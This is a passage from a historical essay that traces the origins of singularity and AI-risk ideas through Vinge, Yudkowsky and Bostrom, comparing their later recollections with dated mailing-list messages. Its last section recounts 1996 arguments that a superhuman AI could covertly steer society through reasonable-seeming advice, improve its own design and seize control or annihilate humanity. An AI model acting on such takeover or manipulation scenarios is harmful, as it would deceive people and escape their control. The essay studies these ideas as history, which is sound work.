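However, Good had published on the subject before 1965. He cited three of his earlier papers in the passage that Vinge quotes, as Vinge noted in a later version of the essay. Vinge had also heard of Good much earlier than 1993, if another of his memories is right. He mentions Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. In the source list he says he can't find where Good stated it, "though I have the clear recollection of hearing about it sometime in the 1960s".

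This is the strongest evidence against treating the two men as strangers. A rule about superiors and inferiors is likely to come up when people talk about superhuman machines. If Vinge heard of the rule in the 1960s, he could have heard of the intelligence explosion in the same conversation or magazine and remembered only the rule.

There are reasons to doubt the recollection, though. It was about thirty years old, and Vinge didn't say who told him or where. The leads he got from the internet, including a 1980 article in *Analog*, were about "metalaw", a proposed set of rules for dealing with extraterrestrials. He may have picked up the rule from talk about aliens and attached Good's name to it afterwards. In the later version of the essay, he still lacked the reference and wrote only that he believed Good had said it. Even if the memory is accurate, "sometime in the 1960s" could mean 1969,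 three years after "Bookworm, Run!"

Vinge's singularity includes the claims that we can create minds better than our own, that those minds will speed up progress by creating still better ones, and that the result will be unintelligible to us. The third claim can't have come from Good, since Vinge complained that Good stopped short of it. It came from Vinge's own failure to write a story about a superhuman mind. Campbell may have had more to do with it than Vinge acknowledged, since he said as an editor that nobody could write such a story, which is already much of the argument.

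Good could have influenced Vinge's idea of a runaway feedback loop. In 1993 Vinge explained that greater intelligence would produce still greater intelligence, "on a still-shorter time scale", and quoted Good on the same page. The *Omni* passage describes superior minds and an impenetrable future but not this loop. Vinge's 2001 account suggests that he already had the loop in mind in 1982, because he recalled thinking that things would change very soon once the "creative impetus" no longer came from us. But by 2001 he had been quoting Good for eight years, so hindsight may have influenced his memory.

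### The word

Von Neumann is a better candidate than Good for a forgotten source of the word. Ulam published his tribute to von Neumann in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, and Vinge taught mathematics. He could have read the tribute as a student, forgotten it, and then recalled the word on a panel in 1982 without remembering where it came from.

But a mathematician would not need Ulam to think of the word. A singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Near an essential singularity, a function comes as close as you like to any value. The term is a natural metaphor for the failure of prediction, and two people with the same training could easily choose it separately. In a 2012 interview, Vinge remembered thinking of black holes, from which little information escapes, and he had used the same image in an *Omni* column within months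 of the panel. The column was on his own list of essays, so he may have reread it before the interview. Even so, it is evidence from the time that he came to the word another way, and no comparable evidence suggests that he took it from Ulam, so coincidence seems more likely.

### Science fiction

Good has received most of the attention because he was a distinguished scientist who stated the idea precisely. But Vinge was a teenager when he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", and science fiction magazines are a much more obvious place to look for the source of his ideas.

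Around 2012 Richard Marshall asked Vinge about connecting minds to computers. Vinge answered that the earliest story he knew about the idea was Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die". His 1993 paper had cited it together with his own story "Bookworm, Run!" on direct links between brains and computers, and he listed the two side by side in his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005). Anderson's story appeared in the magazine *If* in March 1962, when Vinge was seventeen and, by Leggiere's dating, writing "Bookworm, Run!" or about to start it.

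Vinge never said that he had read it by then. He could have first read it in 1969, when Anderson reprinted it in a collection. He did read at least one issue of *If* in the 1960s. Vinge's *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (1993) shows that he had a story in the April 1967 issue, which also contained Larry Niven's "The Ethics of Madness". Vinge cited Niven's story in 1993 and was still describing it to interviewers in 2012. He evidently remembered magazine fiction well, so he is more likely to have named an influence if he was aware of one.

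Stories about raised intelligence were not rare. SF Encyclopedia mentions Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) and Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959). Neither involves a link to a computer, so they don't contradict what Vinge told Marshall. But Algernon is a laboratory mouse whose intelligence surgeons have increased, which is similar to a chimpanzee given the same treatment. Nobody seems to have claimed that Keyes influenced Vinge, and the resemblance alone would be poor evidence, though it does show that Vinge could have found parts of his idea in many places.

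Vinge openly acknowledged a general debt to science fiction. He told Marshall that Anderson, Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov had been his great inspirations for ideas about mind, and he described science fiction as a conversation in which novels and stories are the sentences. He also said that Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), which anticipated the internet and search engines, should have affected him but "went right over my head". Few people mention stories whose point they missed, which suggests that he was trying to remember his influences rather than reciting a canon. When Blaschke asked whether the singularity owed more to science fiction or to mathematics, Vinge said he couldn't tell.

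Readers who know what came later can also read too much into the early work. A review on The Alexandrian says that in "Bookworm, Run!" Vinge asked what happens when science creates the first superhuman intellect, and answered that you get something incomprehensible. But the story's hero is a chimpanzee with human intelligence and a very good reference library. Vinge's own description is more restrained, saying only that the ending mentions some of the consequences.

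### How independent is "independently"?

Vinge told Blaschke that people mostly reach the idea of the singularity "independently". This fits poorly with his 1993 paper, in which he wrote that recognition of the coming change "spread" through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. He gave four references for this, two of them to his own work. He also observed in the paper that radical ideas now took about eighteen months to reach the wider culture, where they had once taken decades. At that speed, people have little chance to think of an idea on their own before they hear it from others.

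The two statements conflict less if we ask whom Vinge was independent of. He probably did not get the singularity from Good. The story came first, Good's work lacked the part Vinge cared about most, and Vinge was looking for predecessors in the 1993 paper. He could have come across Good's idea in the 1960s and forgotten it, but that would matter mainly for the origin of the runaway. Anderson, Asimov and the magazines certainly influenced him, and he never claimed otherwise.

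This affects how much we can learn from Moravec, who seems to have reached the idea independently, since he was already publishing on the subject the year he and Vinge met. But he wrote *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1982) for a series of anthologies edited by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. He and Vinge may have agreed in Pittsburgh because each had worked the idea out on his own, or because they had grown up on the same stories.

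## Does Yudkowsky's story of his change of mind match what he wrote at the time?

Yudkowsky, unlike Moravec, said outright that he got the idea of the singularity from Vinge. That story is about reading one book, and he wrote it down within about two years. In 2008 he told a much longer story, covering several years of mostly private thinking, about how he went from wanting superhuman AI as soon as possible to wanting it to be safe. He was writing to the Extropians list for much of that time, so historians can compare both stories with dated messages.

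### Page 47

On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky gave the page, paragraph and sentence of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* that he said had decided what he would do with his life. His message of 30 November 1996 supports his account of the book and the year. But in his other writing from 1996, he gave Vinge a much smaller part.

Yudkowsky did not mention Vinge when he announced "Staring Into The Singularity" on 18 November 1996. He did mention him on 2 December, while answering list members who thought that talk of the singularity had started to sound like a religion, but he showed little gratitude. He wrote that when he read Vinge's superhuman characters, he felt he was "staring right through the page directly into Vinge's mind". He said his own views came from experience. He had learned from reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that the work of someone cleverer than you is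 almost impossible to comprehend, and from designing computer architectures that being smarter in an area makes progress there much faster. Writing an essay called "Algernon's Law" had convinced him that this also applied to raising intelligence, and he concluded that "there will be a Singularity".

Yudkowsky was defending the idea in this message, so he gave his reasons for believing it and had no need to say where he had first come across it. Telling people who suspected a cult that one sentence by a science fiction writer had converted him would not have helped his case. A historian who had only this message might therefore think that Hofstadter mattered more than Vinge. Yudkowsky also wrote about "the Powers" and "the Beyond", Vinge's terms in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) for godlike minds and for a region of the galaxy where advanced technology works, though he could have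 picked these up from other members of the list.

The same message points to Daniel Keyes as a source. Yudkowsky called himself Eliezer "Algernon" Yudkowsky, after the mouse in Keyes's story, and used "Algernon" for a person with artificially raised intelligence. He later left Keyes out of both the 1998 account of his conversion and the 2008 one, *My Childhood Death Spiral*.

In 2008 Yudkowsky again remembered knowing at once, in 1996, what he would do with the rest of his life. Because he avoided rereading his early writings, this is some evidence that there was a moment of decision. It doesn't support the book's role in that decision, because he mentioned neither Vinge nor page 47. He also denied that the moment had been a "thunderbolt of revelation", although in 1998 he had written that "my world was altered". Each version suits the point he was making at the time, since in 1998 he was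 describing how a greater dream had replaced his childhood ones, and in 2008 he was explaining an error.

In the collected version of his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky says that in 1996 he "encountered the concept of intelligence explosion". That phrase sounds like Good, but it is probably a later substitution, so it isn't evidence that Yudkowsky had come across Good by 1996. The collected text has changed since 2008. Another essay in it refers to his institute as MIRI, a name it took in 2013, and uses "intelligence explosion" almost everywhere but "Singularity" in one sentence. Anyone who quotes the essays on this point should check which version they are using.

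Yudkowsky was already a transhumanist when he read Vinge. In the 1998 message, he said he had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's popular 1990 book about people who hoped to freeze the dead, copy minds into computers and build things atom by atom. It had made him want to explore his favourite fictional worlds as an uploaded mind and build his own planet. In 2008 he recalled that at eleven he had planned to work on nanotechnology, which means building machines at the scale of molecules. Regis's book came out the year he turned eleven, so it may have given him the plan, though he did not connect the two. In 2008 he instead named Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technology that he read at nine, as a major childhood influence.

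Yudkowsky would probably have come across the idea of the singularity before long without Vinge's book. By December 1996, members of the Extropians list discussed it so often that one of them posted a "bi-monthly reaction" saying how much he hated the idea. Even if the book only introduced Yudkowsky to the idea a year earlier, it still influenced him. But a teenager with these interests, on that list, seems unlikely to have gone into something else entirely without it.

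The goal Yudkowsky took from Vinge was also less about AI than his later story implies. In December 1996 he ranked the things people should work on to reach the singularity, with enhancing human intelligence first and AI last, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything so complex. In 2008 he remembered having wanted "a superintelligence, any superintelligence" from 1996 on, and dated his hopes of making people smarter to before he came across Vinge's idea. He remembered the order more accurately in December 2002, when he mentioned ideas about human enhancement from "before specializing in AI". (A reader quoted that message in the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.) By 2008 he may have forgotten the enhancement plan, or left it out because the story was about AI.

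People who never saw the 1998 message have had to guess who influenced Yudkowsky. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* admitted having assumed in 2008 that he was a disciple of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and then described him as "no one's follower", without mentioning Vinge in either description.

### The turn towards safety, as told in 2008

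Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog essays in September 2008. GreaterWrong (2008), which carries LessWrong's posts, dates the first five to consecutive days, so he was writing fast. He also had something to teach, and said in *My Best and Worst Mistake* that he wanted to "leave a trail" to a place he had reached partly by accident.

In Yudkowsky's account, his parents told him as a child that experience mattered more than intelligence, and he decided that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. Later somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, given that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. This sounded to him like what his parents had said, and he concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality" with it.

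In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky wrote that his optimism first weakened in "I think, 1997 or 1998". Other enthusiasts were arguing that nanotechnology would be easy to defend against, and some talked about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that offence had been beating defence since 1945. He remembered this debate as the first time he noticed that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at risk. He kept his plan to build AI as fast as possible, but with a new reason, that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology.

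Meanwhile, Yudkowsky had worked out an argument for ignoring the possibility that life is meaningless when deciding what to do. This gave him an answer to anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Either wiping out humanity was right, or nothing was right, in which case building the superintelligence was no worse than anything else.

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a doubt came to him in 2000. Perhaps some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. He did not put this in algebra, but algebra makes it easy to see what the doubt does to the argument. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, M the worth of an action if it does, and N the worth of the same action if it does not. The expected worth of the action is then

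pM + (1 − p)N

The old argument assumed that N was zero for every action, so the second term could not affect which action was best. (Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that 100 for every action would have worked just as well.) But if people still care about staying alive in a meaningless universe, N is lower for actions that kill them, and the second term can affect the choice.

Yudkowsky's first response was that if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people with such preferences would have a motive to fight his project, and the fight could do harm if life did have a meaning. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and would probably rather not die. He felt that someone who helps out of altruism should not have cause to regret it. So he began working out a fallback morality for the AI, which he saw as a patch for a small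 hole in an otherwise perfect theory.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky described 2001 as a year of grudging concessions. Friendly AI was a contingency plan, and having one let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without changing much else. He gave up a 1999 scheme for an open-source AI project, but he still intended to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

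In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky attributes the final break to a science fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect forced a particular outcome with no mind behind it. Together with human intelligence and natural selection, this gave him three examples of what he called an optimization process, something that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He could now imagine a machine that steered the future anywhere, depending on the goals its designers put in. He saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing and turned everything in reach into idle computers and unused stores of energy. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dated this realization to "late 2002" and said it made him stop and admit that he did not know how to build AI safely.

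Yudkowsky warned his readers that memory is "reconstructed each time we recall". In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he said that he wasn't sure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. Two essays later he gave the date as late 2002 without any such warning.

### The dated messages

| Date | What he wrote then | What he remembered in 2008 |
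|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1996 | "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" | The same goal |
| 2 December 1996 | The Powers will "of course" be ethical; nanotechnology "will turn the Earth into gray goo" | The same belief about ethics, but he first noticed a risk to humanity in 1997 or 1998 |
| 7 September 1998 | Still sure the Powers will be ethical, but "no longer sure that this precludes taking us apart for spare atoms" | Progress towards superintelligence seemed "a pure good without a hint of danger" |
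| 14 September 2000 | An AI can have default goals in case life has no meaning; "convinced" that he needs to write a page on Friendly AI | The same idea about goals, which came from a doubt of his own and concern for a funder |
| 6 November 2000 | "I used to be somewhat cavalier about the issue of Friendly AI" | In 2001 he was still not admitting any important mistake |
| 18 April 2001 | The first draft of "Friendly AI" is open for comment | In 2001 Friendly AI was his contingency plan |

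The 2008 essays date the practical turn correctly. On 14 September 2000, Yudkowsky said that at some point he would have to put other work aside and write about Friendly AI. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) reminded the Extropians list of this plan and explained why carrying it out had taken eight months. He had meant to write a small section of a longer paper on AI design, but the draft, which became *Creating Friendly AI*, had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the paper.

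Yudkowsky's later account of his old belief in objective morality is also accurate. In 1996 and 1998 he was sure that superhuman minds would be ethical. In November 2000, within weeks of changing course, he told a list member called Spike that he had been cavalier mostly because he "took objective morality as the default assumption". He gave almost the same explanation eight years later.

Yudkowsky's 2008 account matches his earlier writing best on the fallback morality. In September 2000, he wrote that, unlike two years earlier, he believed programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if there was no meaning of life. Few people would come up with such an odd, technical idea by guessing what their younger self must have thought. He probably didn't copy it from the archive in 2008 either, since he said he couldn't stand to read his old writing. The people who corrected his memory may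 have helped, but he didn't say what they had corrected.

Yudkowsky remembered that in 2001 he was still repeating his old arguments against government control of technology and against "relinquishment", meaning giving up a technology altogether. The table of contents of his April 2001 draft supports him on this point. In the draft's section on policies, he put a minus sign next to regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign next to "selective support".

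Yudkowsky was less accurate about how stubborn he had been. His 2008 essays describe him in 2001 as making one small concession after another without ever saying outright that he was wrong. But by November 2000 he had told a public mailing list that he used to be cavalier, named the assumption responsible and said that he had "since gotten over this". He did not go nearly as far as saying that his plan would have killed everyone, but he did admit a mistake. He may have underrated his earlier willingness to do so, as Conway and Ross's students underrated their earlier study skills.

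### When he first thought AI might kill everyone

The largest mismatch concerns human survival. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky wrote that his attitudes had rested on the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, and that he dropped this assumption only around 2001. But in September 1998 he had told the Extropians list that superhuman minds might erase us for "simple efficiency", and that he no longer thought they would need to feel threatened first. He said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, those he loved and the entire human race. He added that his commitment to the singularity was fairly unaffected by whether the probability of such outcomes was 0% or 90%.

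Yudkowsky had considered that AI might kill everyone at least two years before he began work on preventing it, but he did not treat this as an objection. He asked whether it was so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater", and said humanity would die out within a billion years anyway.

The contradiction is a little smaller if "danger" means danger to what is good rather than to people. In 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that whatever superhuman minds did would be ethical, so he could expect them to kill everyone and still think it right to build them. The speech he wrote in 2008 for Eliezer1997 also allows for the possibility that wiping out humanity is the right thing to do. But a reader of the 2008 essays would think that the young Yudkowsky had failed to see the danger, when in 1998 he clearly saw the danger to people and was prepared to go ahead anyway.

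This also changes the meaning of the final break. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that until 2002 he had not realised "that Nature was allowed to kill me". He had written about exactly that in 1998, in rather grand language. His own explanation is that he had not understood it "on a gut level", but no document can show what he felt at eighteen. A simpler explanation is that in 1998 he imagined humanity dying for the sake of something better, which is much easier to accept than dying for nothing. By late 2002 he had realised that his design would produce nothing of value.

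Yudkowsky probably also dates his nanotechnology scare a little late. He remembered noticing in 1997 or 1998 that humanity's survival was at stake, and being astonished that he had missed it. But in December 1996 he had already written that nanotechnology would turn the Earth into gray goo, the usual term for self-copying machines that consume everything, and there too he gave this as a reason to raise human intelligence first. The remark was only a clause in a long, angry message, so he may have been repeating a familiar phrase, and may have first taken the risk seriously during the debate he remembered. If so, he was recalling when the risk began to matter to him, which is harder to date than when he first mentioned it.

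### The critics and the funder

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky describes the doubt of 2000 as something that occurred to him, and he gives no one on the mailing list any part in it. But the list's archive shows that many people were asking him about the subject in September 2000. On 5 September, in a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?", the programmer Hal Finney argued that an AI could not choose its own goals from nothing, because choosing requires some way of ranking the options, and a ranking is already a set of goals. He compared choosing your own goals to proving your own axioms. Yudkowsky replied, "Then there's no problem, is there?"

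Nine days later Yudkowsky was arguing with Samantha Atkins, another list member. She thought it was a serious flaw to expect an AI that had never experienced being human to settle people's disputes. She also thought any intelligent system might rebel if others kept it from its goals, and complained that he had left the AI's initial goals undecided. He rejected most of this, but opened his reply by saying he had been "convinced of one thing", that he needed to write about Friendly AI.

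The list members therefore deserve more credit than they get in the 2008 essays, though how much more is uncertain. Being convinced that you should write a page about a subject is different from being convinced that you were wrong about it. You might write the page because people keep misunderstanding you. Yudkowsky also presented the idea of default goals as something he already believed, and he did not say that anybody on the list had given it to him. Finney's argument points in the same direction, since an AI that cannot find its own goals needs a programmer to supply them, but Yudkowsky could have reached his new view before he read it. (Bostrom may have had a part in the change too. An exchange with Marvin Minsky in October 2000 came too late to have started it.)

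Critics appear elsewhere in the essays. An unnamed person asked early on whether a superintelligence would be moral, and in 2002 a reader named Emil Gilliam suggested that Yudkowsky's designs were too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would be too hard for human engineers to build. In 2008 he wrote that he didn't know whether he had invented this reply or read it somewhere. But he credited himself with the decisive steps, in 2000 and 2002.

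One reader's memory suggests that other people were worried before *Creating Friendly AI* came out. In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the reader recalled "my intense relief" at its release, which they placed in late 2000 or early 2001. The comment was written more than seven years later, but the date they gave is only slightly too early if they meant the April draft.

Yudkowsky also recalled being concerned for Brian Atkins. The archive can show whether he could have had this thought at the time, but not whether he did. He remembered Atkins as already paying for the institute, which began in 2000, and he was describing the fallback morality by 14 September. If concern for Atkins did prompt the fallback morality, he would have had the thought in the months between. This is possible, since he was signing his messages as a research fellow of the institute by then.

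The messages from that September don't mention Atkins's feelings, but this proves nothing, because people don't usually tell a public mailing list that they are worried about killing their main donor. Good evidence would have to come from private letters from the summer of 2000, or possibly from Atkins's memory if Yudkowsky had raised the matter with him.

Without them, the case for the story is that it is specific and does not make Yudkowsky look especially good, since in it he was troubled that people might want to live only after he thought of his funder. The case against it is that he was writing eight years later and wanted to teach a lesson about perfectionism, which the story illustrates neatly. He also wrote out his thoughts from 2000 as if quoting them, and nobody remembers an inner conversation word for word for that long. He told readers that his reasons for starting work on the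 problem "don't matter at all", because only the work made him better at it. He may be right, but that belief gave him little reason to check whether he had remembered them correctly.

### The break in 2002

The later part of the story has much weaker support than the turn of 2000. Yudkowsky said the crucial insight came from an unfinished piece of fiction that he would not show anyone. The reader who remembered being relieved thought that the change had "mostly happened about a year earlier" than he said. They could both be right, because other people could see him start work on Friendly AI in 2000 and 2001, but only he could know when he gave up on his old design. On his website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to treat anything he wrote up to the end of 2001 as another person's work. That cutoff is closer to the reader's date than to the one he gave in his story.

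Yudkowsky probably inferred "late 2002" from other facts. He connected the insight with a long paper, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which he remembered writing in 2002, and he said he had missed the obvious "for six damned years", which is the time from 1996 to 2002. The paper helps date the break, but it only shows that the break came after he had drafted the paper, if he remembered the order correctly.

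The reader who quoted Yudkowsky's message of 9 December 2002 wanted to know whether the realisation had made him reconsider AI as the best route to the singularity. In the message, Yudkowsky offered his old ideas about human enhancement to anyone who could find at least a hundred million dollars a year to pursue them. The reader could not tell whether he had written this before or after the realisation. Yudkowsky might have been looking for an alternative to AI because he had just seen how dangerous his plan was, or explaining, as he had for years, why AI was the only affordable option.

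It is also unclear how suddenly Yudkowsky changed his mind. In the essay on 2001, he regretted that his gradual concessions had left him without "a single watershed moment". In the next essay he named one, qualified by "if I had to pick", and later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that everything had fallen into place "at once". These accounts are compatible, since a slow change can end suddenly. But he may have misremembered a gradual change as a sudden one, as Darwin did when he recalled a slower insight as a single flash, and there is no known notebook of Yudkowsky's to check his memory against.

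A historian could narrow the date by searching the archive of SL4, Yudkowsky's own mailing list, for his earliest uses of "optimization process" in the general sense he described. His date would be wrong if they appeared in early 2002, and about right if they began in the winter of 2002 to 2003. Even then, the historian would have only his word that the idea came from a story.

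## Did Bostrom's concern with AI come before the transhumanists?

Bostrom has said that he expected AI to transform humanity's prospects before he met anyone else interested in the question. If he is right, he is a better example of someone reaching this view alone than Yudkowsky, who said he got the idea of the singularity from Vinge's book. But the story journalists repeat about Bostrom is about how he discovered philosophy as a teenager.

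### The library book

Khatchadourian (2015) told the story in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*. Bostrom told it himself on *Sommar i P1*, a Swedish radio programme in which well-known people talk about their lives. Karbing (2022) translated the talk into English in *Nick Bostrom*. Bostrom mentioned the 2017 Swedish edition of his book *Superintelligence* in the talk, and Karbing said in June 2022 that the broadcast was from a few years earlier, so Bostrom was speaking about thirty years after the event. He told the story again to Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, some time after his Oxford institute closed in 2024.

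| Telling | When it happened | The book | Where he read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatchadourian, 2015 | 1989 | An anthology of 19th-century German philosophy, including Nietzsche and Schopenhauer | A clearing in a nearby forest |
| Radio talk, between 2017 and 2022 | Year eight or nine of school, aged about 15 | An anthology of 19th-century German philosophers; he thinks Schopenhauer was in it, and "probably" Nietzsche | Under an apple tree in his grandparents' garden |
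| Raskin, 2024 or later | Aged about 15 | An anthology of 19th-century philosophers | He did not say |

The two accounts agree on the library, the anthology and Bostrom's age, and differ only on where he read the book. The year fits too, since a Swede who was 42 in November 2015 would normally have finished year nine in the summer of 1989. Later in the radio talk, Bostrom described cycling out to the forest after school in those years to read and write poems. Khatchadourian, who describes the clearing in his own words and not in a quotation, could easily have put the first book there by mistake. But Bostrom could also have mixed up the two places himself, in either telling.

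Bostrom sent Khatchadourian a photograph of an oil painting he had made soon afterwards, called "The First Day". It shows strange figures crammed into dense undergrowth, with a hawk and a radiant sun beyond. If he chose the title at the time, the painting is good evidence that he felt his life had started again. It doesn't show where he had been reading, because he could have read under an apple tree and still painted a forest.

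*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a book about people who work on preventing global disasters, also sets the scene in the forest clearing. Ough interviewed Bostrom, but he took this scene from *The New Yorker*, which he quotes. Two published versions therefore have the clearing and one has the apple tree, but the two are not independent.

Bostrom is fairly careful to say what he can't remember. On the radio he said he didn't know why he had gone to the library that day. He also told Ough that he could no longer recall which dinner was which from when he was seeking money to start his institute. These admissions are a reason to trust him a little more when he is definite.

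The library story has nothing to do with AI. It is about a bored schoolboy who discovered that he liked learning, and he later lost interest in the philosophers who had excited him. A historian who uses it to explain Bostrom's concern with AI is adding a connection that Bostrom did not make in any of these tellings.

### What he believed before 1996

Bostrom's interests changed in Stockholm, where he studied philosophy and physics from 1994 to 1996. He gave up poetry and the classics for analytic philosophy, science and the future of technology, which he described in the radio talk as moving from a romantic to a modern epoch. In January 1996 he moved to London and got online, where a website of links kept by Anders Sandberg, another Swede, led him to the transhumanist mailing lists. By then, he said, he had "long" thought that AI might fundamentally change humanity's prospects, as might biomedical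 ways of raising intelligence or altering moods.

Khatchadourian seems at first to disagree, calling *Superintelligence* a response to ideas that Bostrom "encountered two decades ago, when he became a transhumanist". But later in the profile he writes that Bostrom had an intuition that technology could transform the world before he knew that people in the Extropians' discussion group shared it. Both statements can be true if Bostrom arrived with a general expectation and learned some of the particular arguments from the group.

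Bostrom's claim about what he thought "long" before 1996 covers only the expectation that AI would change the world enormously. Many transhumanists expected this without fearing AI. Fearing that AI will cause a catastrophe is a separate belief, which someone can hold without having a remedy in mind. Proposing that people design an AI's goals so that it does no harm goes further than either.

Bostrom's studies show that he was interested in AI early. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists artificial intelligence among the subjects of his degree at Gothenburg, which he took from 1992 to 1994, and a master's thesis in computational neuroscience in London in 1996. These dates could be checked against university records. But many people studied AI in the early 1990s without expecting machines to surpass humans.

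On the radio Bostrom also remembered reading the second volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing* while he waited for his military service assessment, before he went to university. The book is a landmark 1986 work on neural networks, which are computer models loosely based on the brain. The second volume is about psychological and biological models, so he may have read it to learn about people. But if the memory is accurate, he was reading modern science before the supposed break in Stockholm, so he may have remembered a gradual change of interests as a sudden one.

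The most promising evidence is a poem called "Requiem", which Khatchadourian dates to 1995. Bostrom told him it was "a signing-off letter to an earlier self". Khatchadourian gives only Bostrom's summary of the poem. In it, a general oversleeps, finds his troops have left without him and rides hard to catch up, until a jet roars overhead and he understands he is obsolete. The lesson, according to the summary, is that courage and nobility are no match for machines.

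Bostrom read the whole poem on the radio, and it is more specific than the summary. In Karbing's translation, the general hands over command to "optimised social systems, artificial neural networks and medicated superhumans". A white rat asks what Mozart's music is worth compared with stimulating the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in pleasure. The poem therefore includes AI, artificially improved people and mood manipulation, the three things Bostrom said he had been thinking about before he went online.

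If he wrote those lines in 1995, they strongly support what he said. However, he read the poem aloud a few minutes before describing his early views, so the match is not independent. The date is also uncertain, because it seems to come from what he told Khatchadourian twenty years later. No copy from the 1990s has turned up, and he could have revised the text before reading it on air. An old computer file or a copy he had sent to a friend would be much better evidence than the broadcast.

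Even if "Requiem" had a firm date, it would support only the first belief. The general asks his horse whether his species is doomed, but then he goes home, has breakfast and reads the newspaper, knowing that the state will pay him a pension. The poem is a joke about becoming obsolete, and nobody in it tries to stop the machines or change their goals.

Another reason to think Bostrom reached the first belief without the transhumanists' help is that he told Raskin he did not read science fiction when he was young. Khatchadourian also reports that he dislikes it. If so, he did not get the idea from the stories that Vinge and perhaps Moravec grew up on. But he could have found it in popular science. Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation* (1986), has a chapter on thinking machines, and Bostrom was citing Drexler on the mailing list by September 1996. He could have read the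 same books as the Extropians without being influenced by them.

Sandberg is another possible source of Bostrom's concern with AI. He took his doctorate at the University of Stockholm, where Bostrom had been a student. But Bostrom remembered finding Sandberg's website only after moving to London, and said he had never met anyone who shared his interests. If he was right, they had not met earlier, though it would still be worth asking both men.

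### The messages of August and September 1996

The first dated records of Bostrom's views on AI are his messages to the Extropians list. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, told members on 25 July that the list had moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing in its archive. The earliest message from Bostrom found so far is from 13 August, less than three weeks later, but he may have joined months earlier.

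In it, Bostrom urged every transhumanist to read a short paper by Robin Hanson about the Great Filter. Hanson argued that because we see no sign of other civilisations, at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely unlikely. If that step is still ahead of us, we will probably die out before we spread through space. Nine days later, Bostrom called a new version of the paper one of the most stimulating transhumanist documents he had read, so he had presumably read several. He was therefore already learning about human extinction from the transhumanists before he wrote his earliest known message about dangerous AI.

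Khatchadourian explains the Great Filter at some length as part of Bostrom's thinking, but the passage does not mention Hanson. Bostrom did not mention him in the radio talk either. These omissions are not suspicious, since a general audience has little need of Hanson's name. But anyone who relied on these two accounts would miss an influence that Bostrom had been enthusiastic about at the time.

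On 27 August, Bostrom joined an argument between Hanson and Max More about whether the behaviour of powerful agents depends more on values or on social institutions. By 3 September the discussion had turned to AI, and Bostrom replied to Hanson's claim that the police would hunt down an AI that misbehaved. He said this might work for a moderately clever machine. People could switch it off if it was in a laboratory, and if it was running a bank it could do a lot of economic damage but would hardly destroy everyone. He thought this reasoning did not hold for a machine a million times faster than a human brain.

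He argued that such a machine could influence society through suggestions that all seemed reasonable, while appearing to care about everyone's welfare. How far it could go would depend on how many regularities in human behaviour it could discover that people had missed, and on how close the world already was to disaster. His examples of such dangers were an accidental virus and growing hatred between China and the United States. He concluded that if there were only one such AI in the world and it was malicious, it could probably "annihilate humanity within decades".

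Dan Clemmensen answered five hours later. He thought an AI could add to its own computing capacity, use its greater intelligence to find further improvements, and destroy humanity in weeks. The next day Hanson claimed that several AIs would be roughly equal and could police each other. Bostrom replied that one AI might get far ahead by repeatedly improving its own design, and added in brackets, "I think this is Dan Clemmensen's view". He wrote that this AI could win with a nanotechnology laboratory before anyone else knew a contest had begun. He called the version in his earlier message the "slower scenario".

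On the Tuesday, Bostrom described an AI that needed decades and worked by persuasion, but by the Wednesday, after Clemmensen's reply, he was describing one that could improve itself and take over almost at once. He may have come across the idea of runaway improvement before, but he did not use it on the Tuesday, when it would have made his argument much stronger. Khatchadourian is therefore probably right that Bostrom owed this part of *Superintelligence* to the transhumanists.

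It is harder to say where Bostrom's fear of AI came from. Within three weeks of his earliest surviving message, he was arguing against one of the list's best-known members that AI could wipe out humanity. He had thought about the details and did not sound as if he was repeating what the group had taught him. On the radio he remembered being frustrated that so many transhumanists assumed technology was bound to do good, and these messages show that he did argue against that kind of confidence in 1996.

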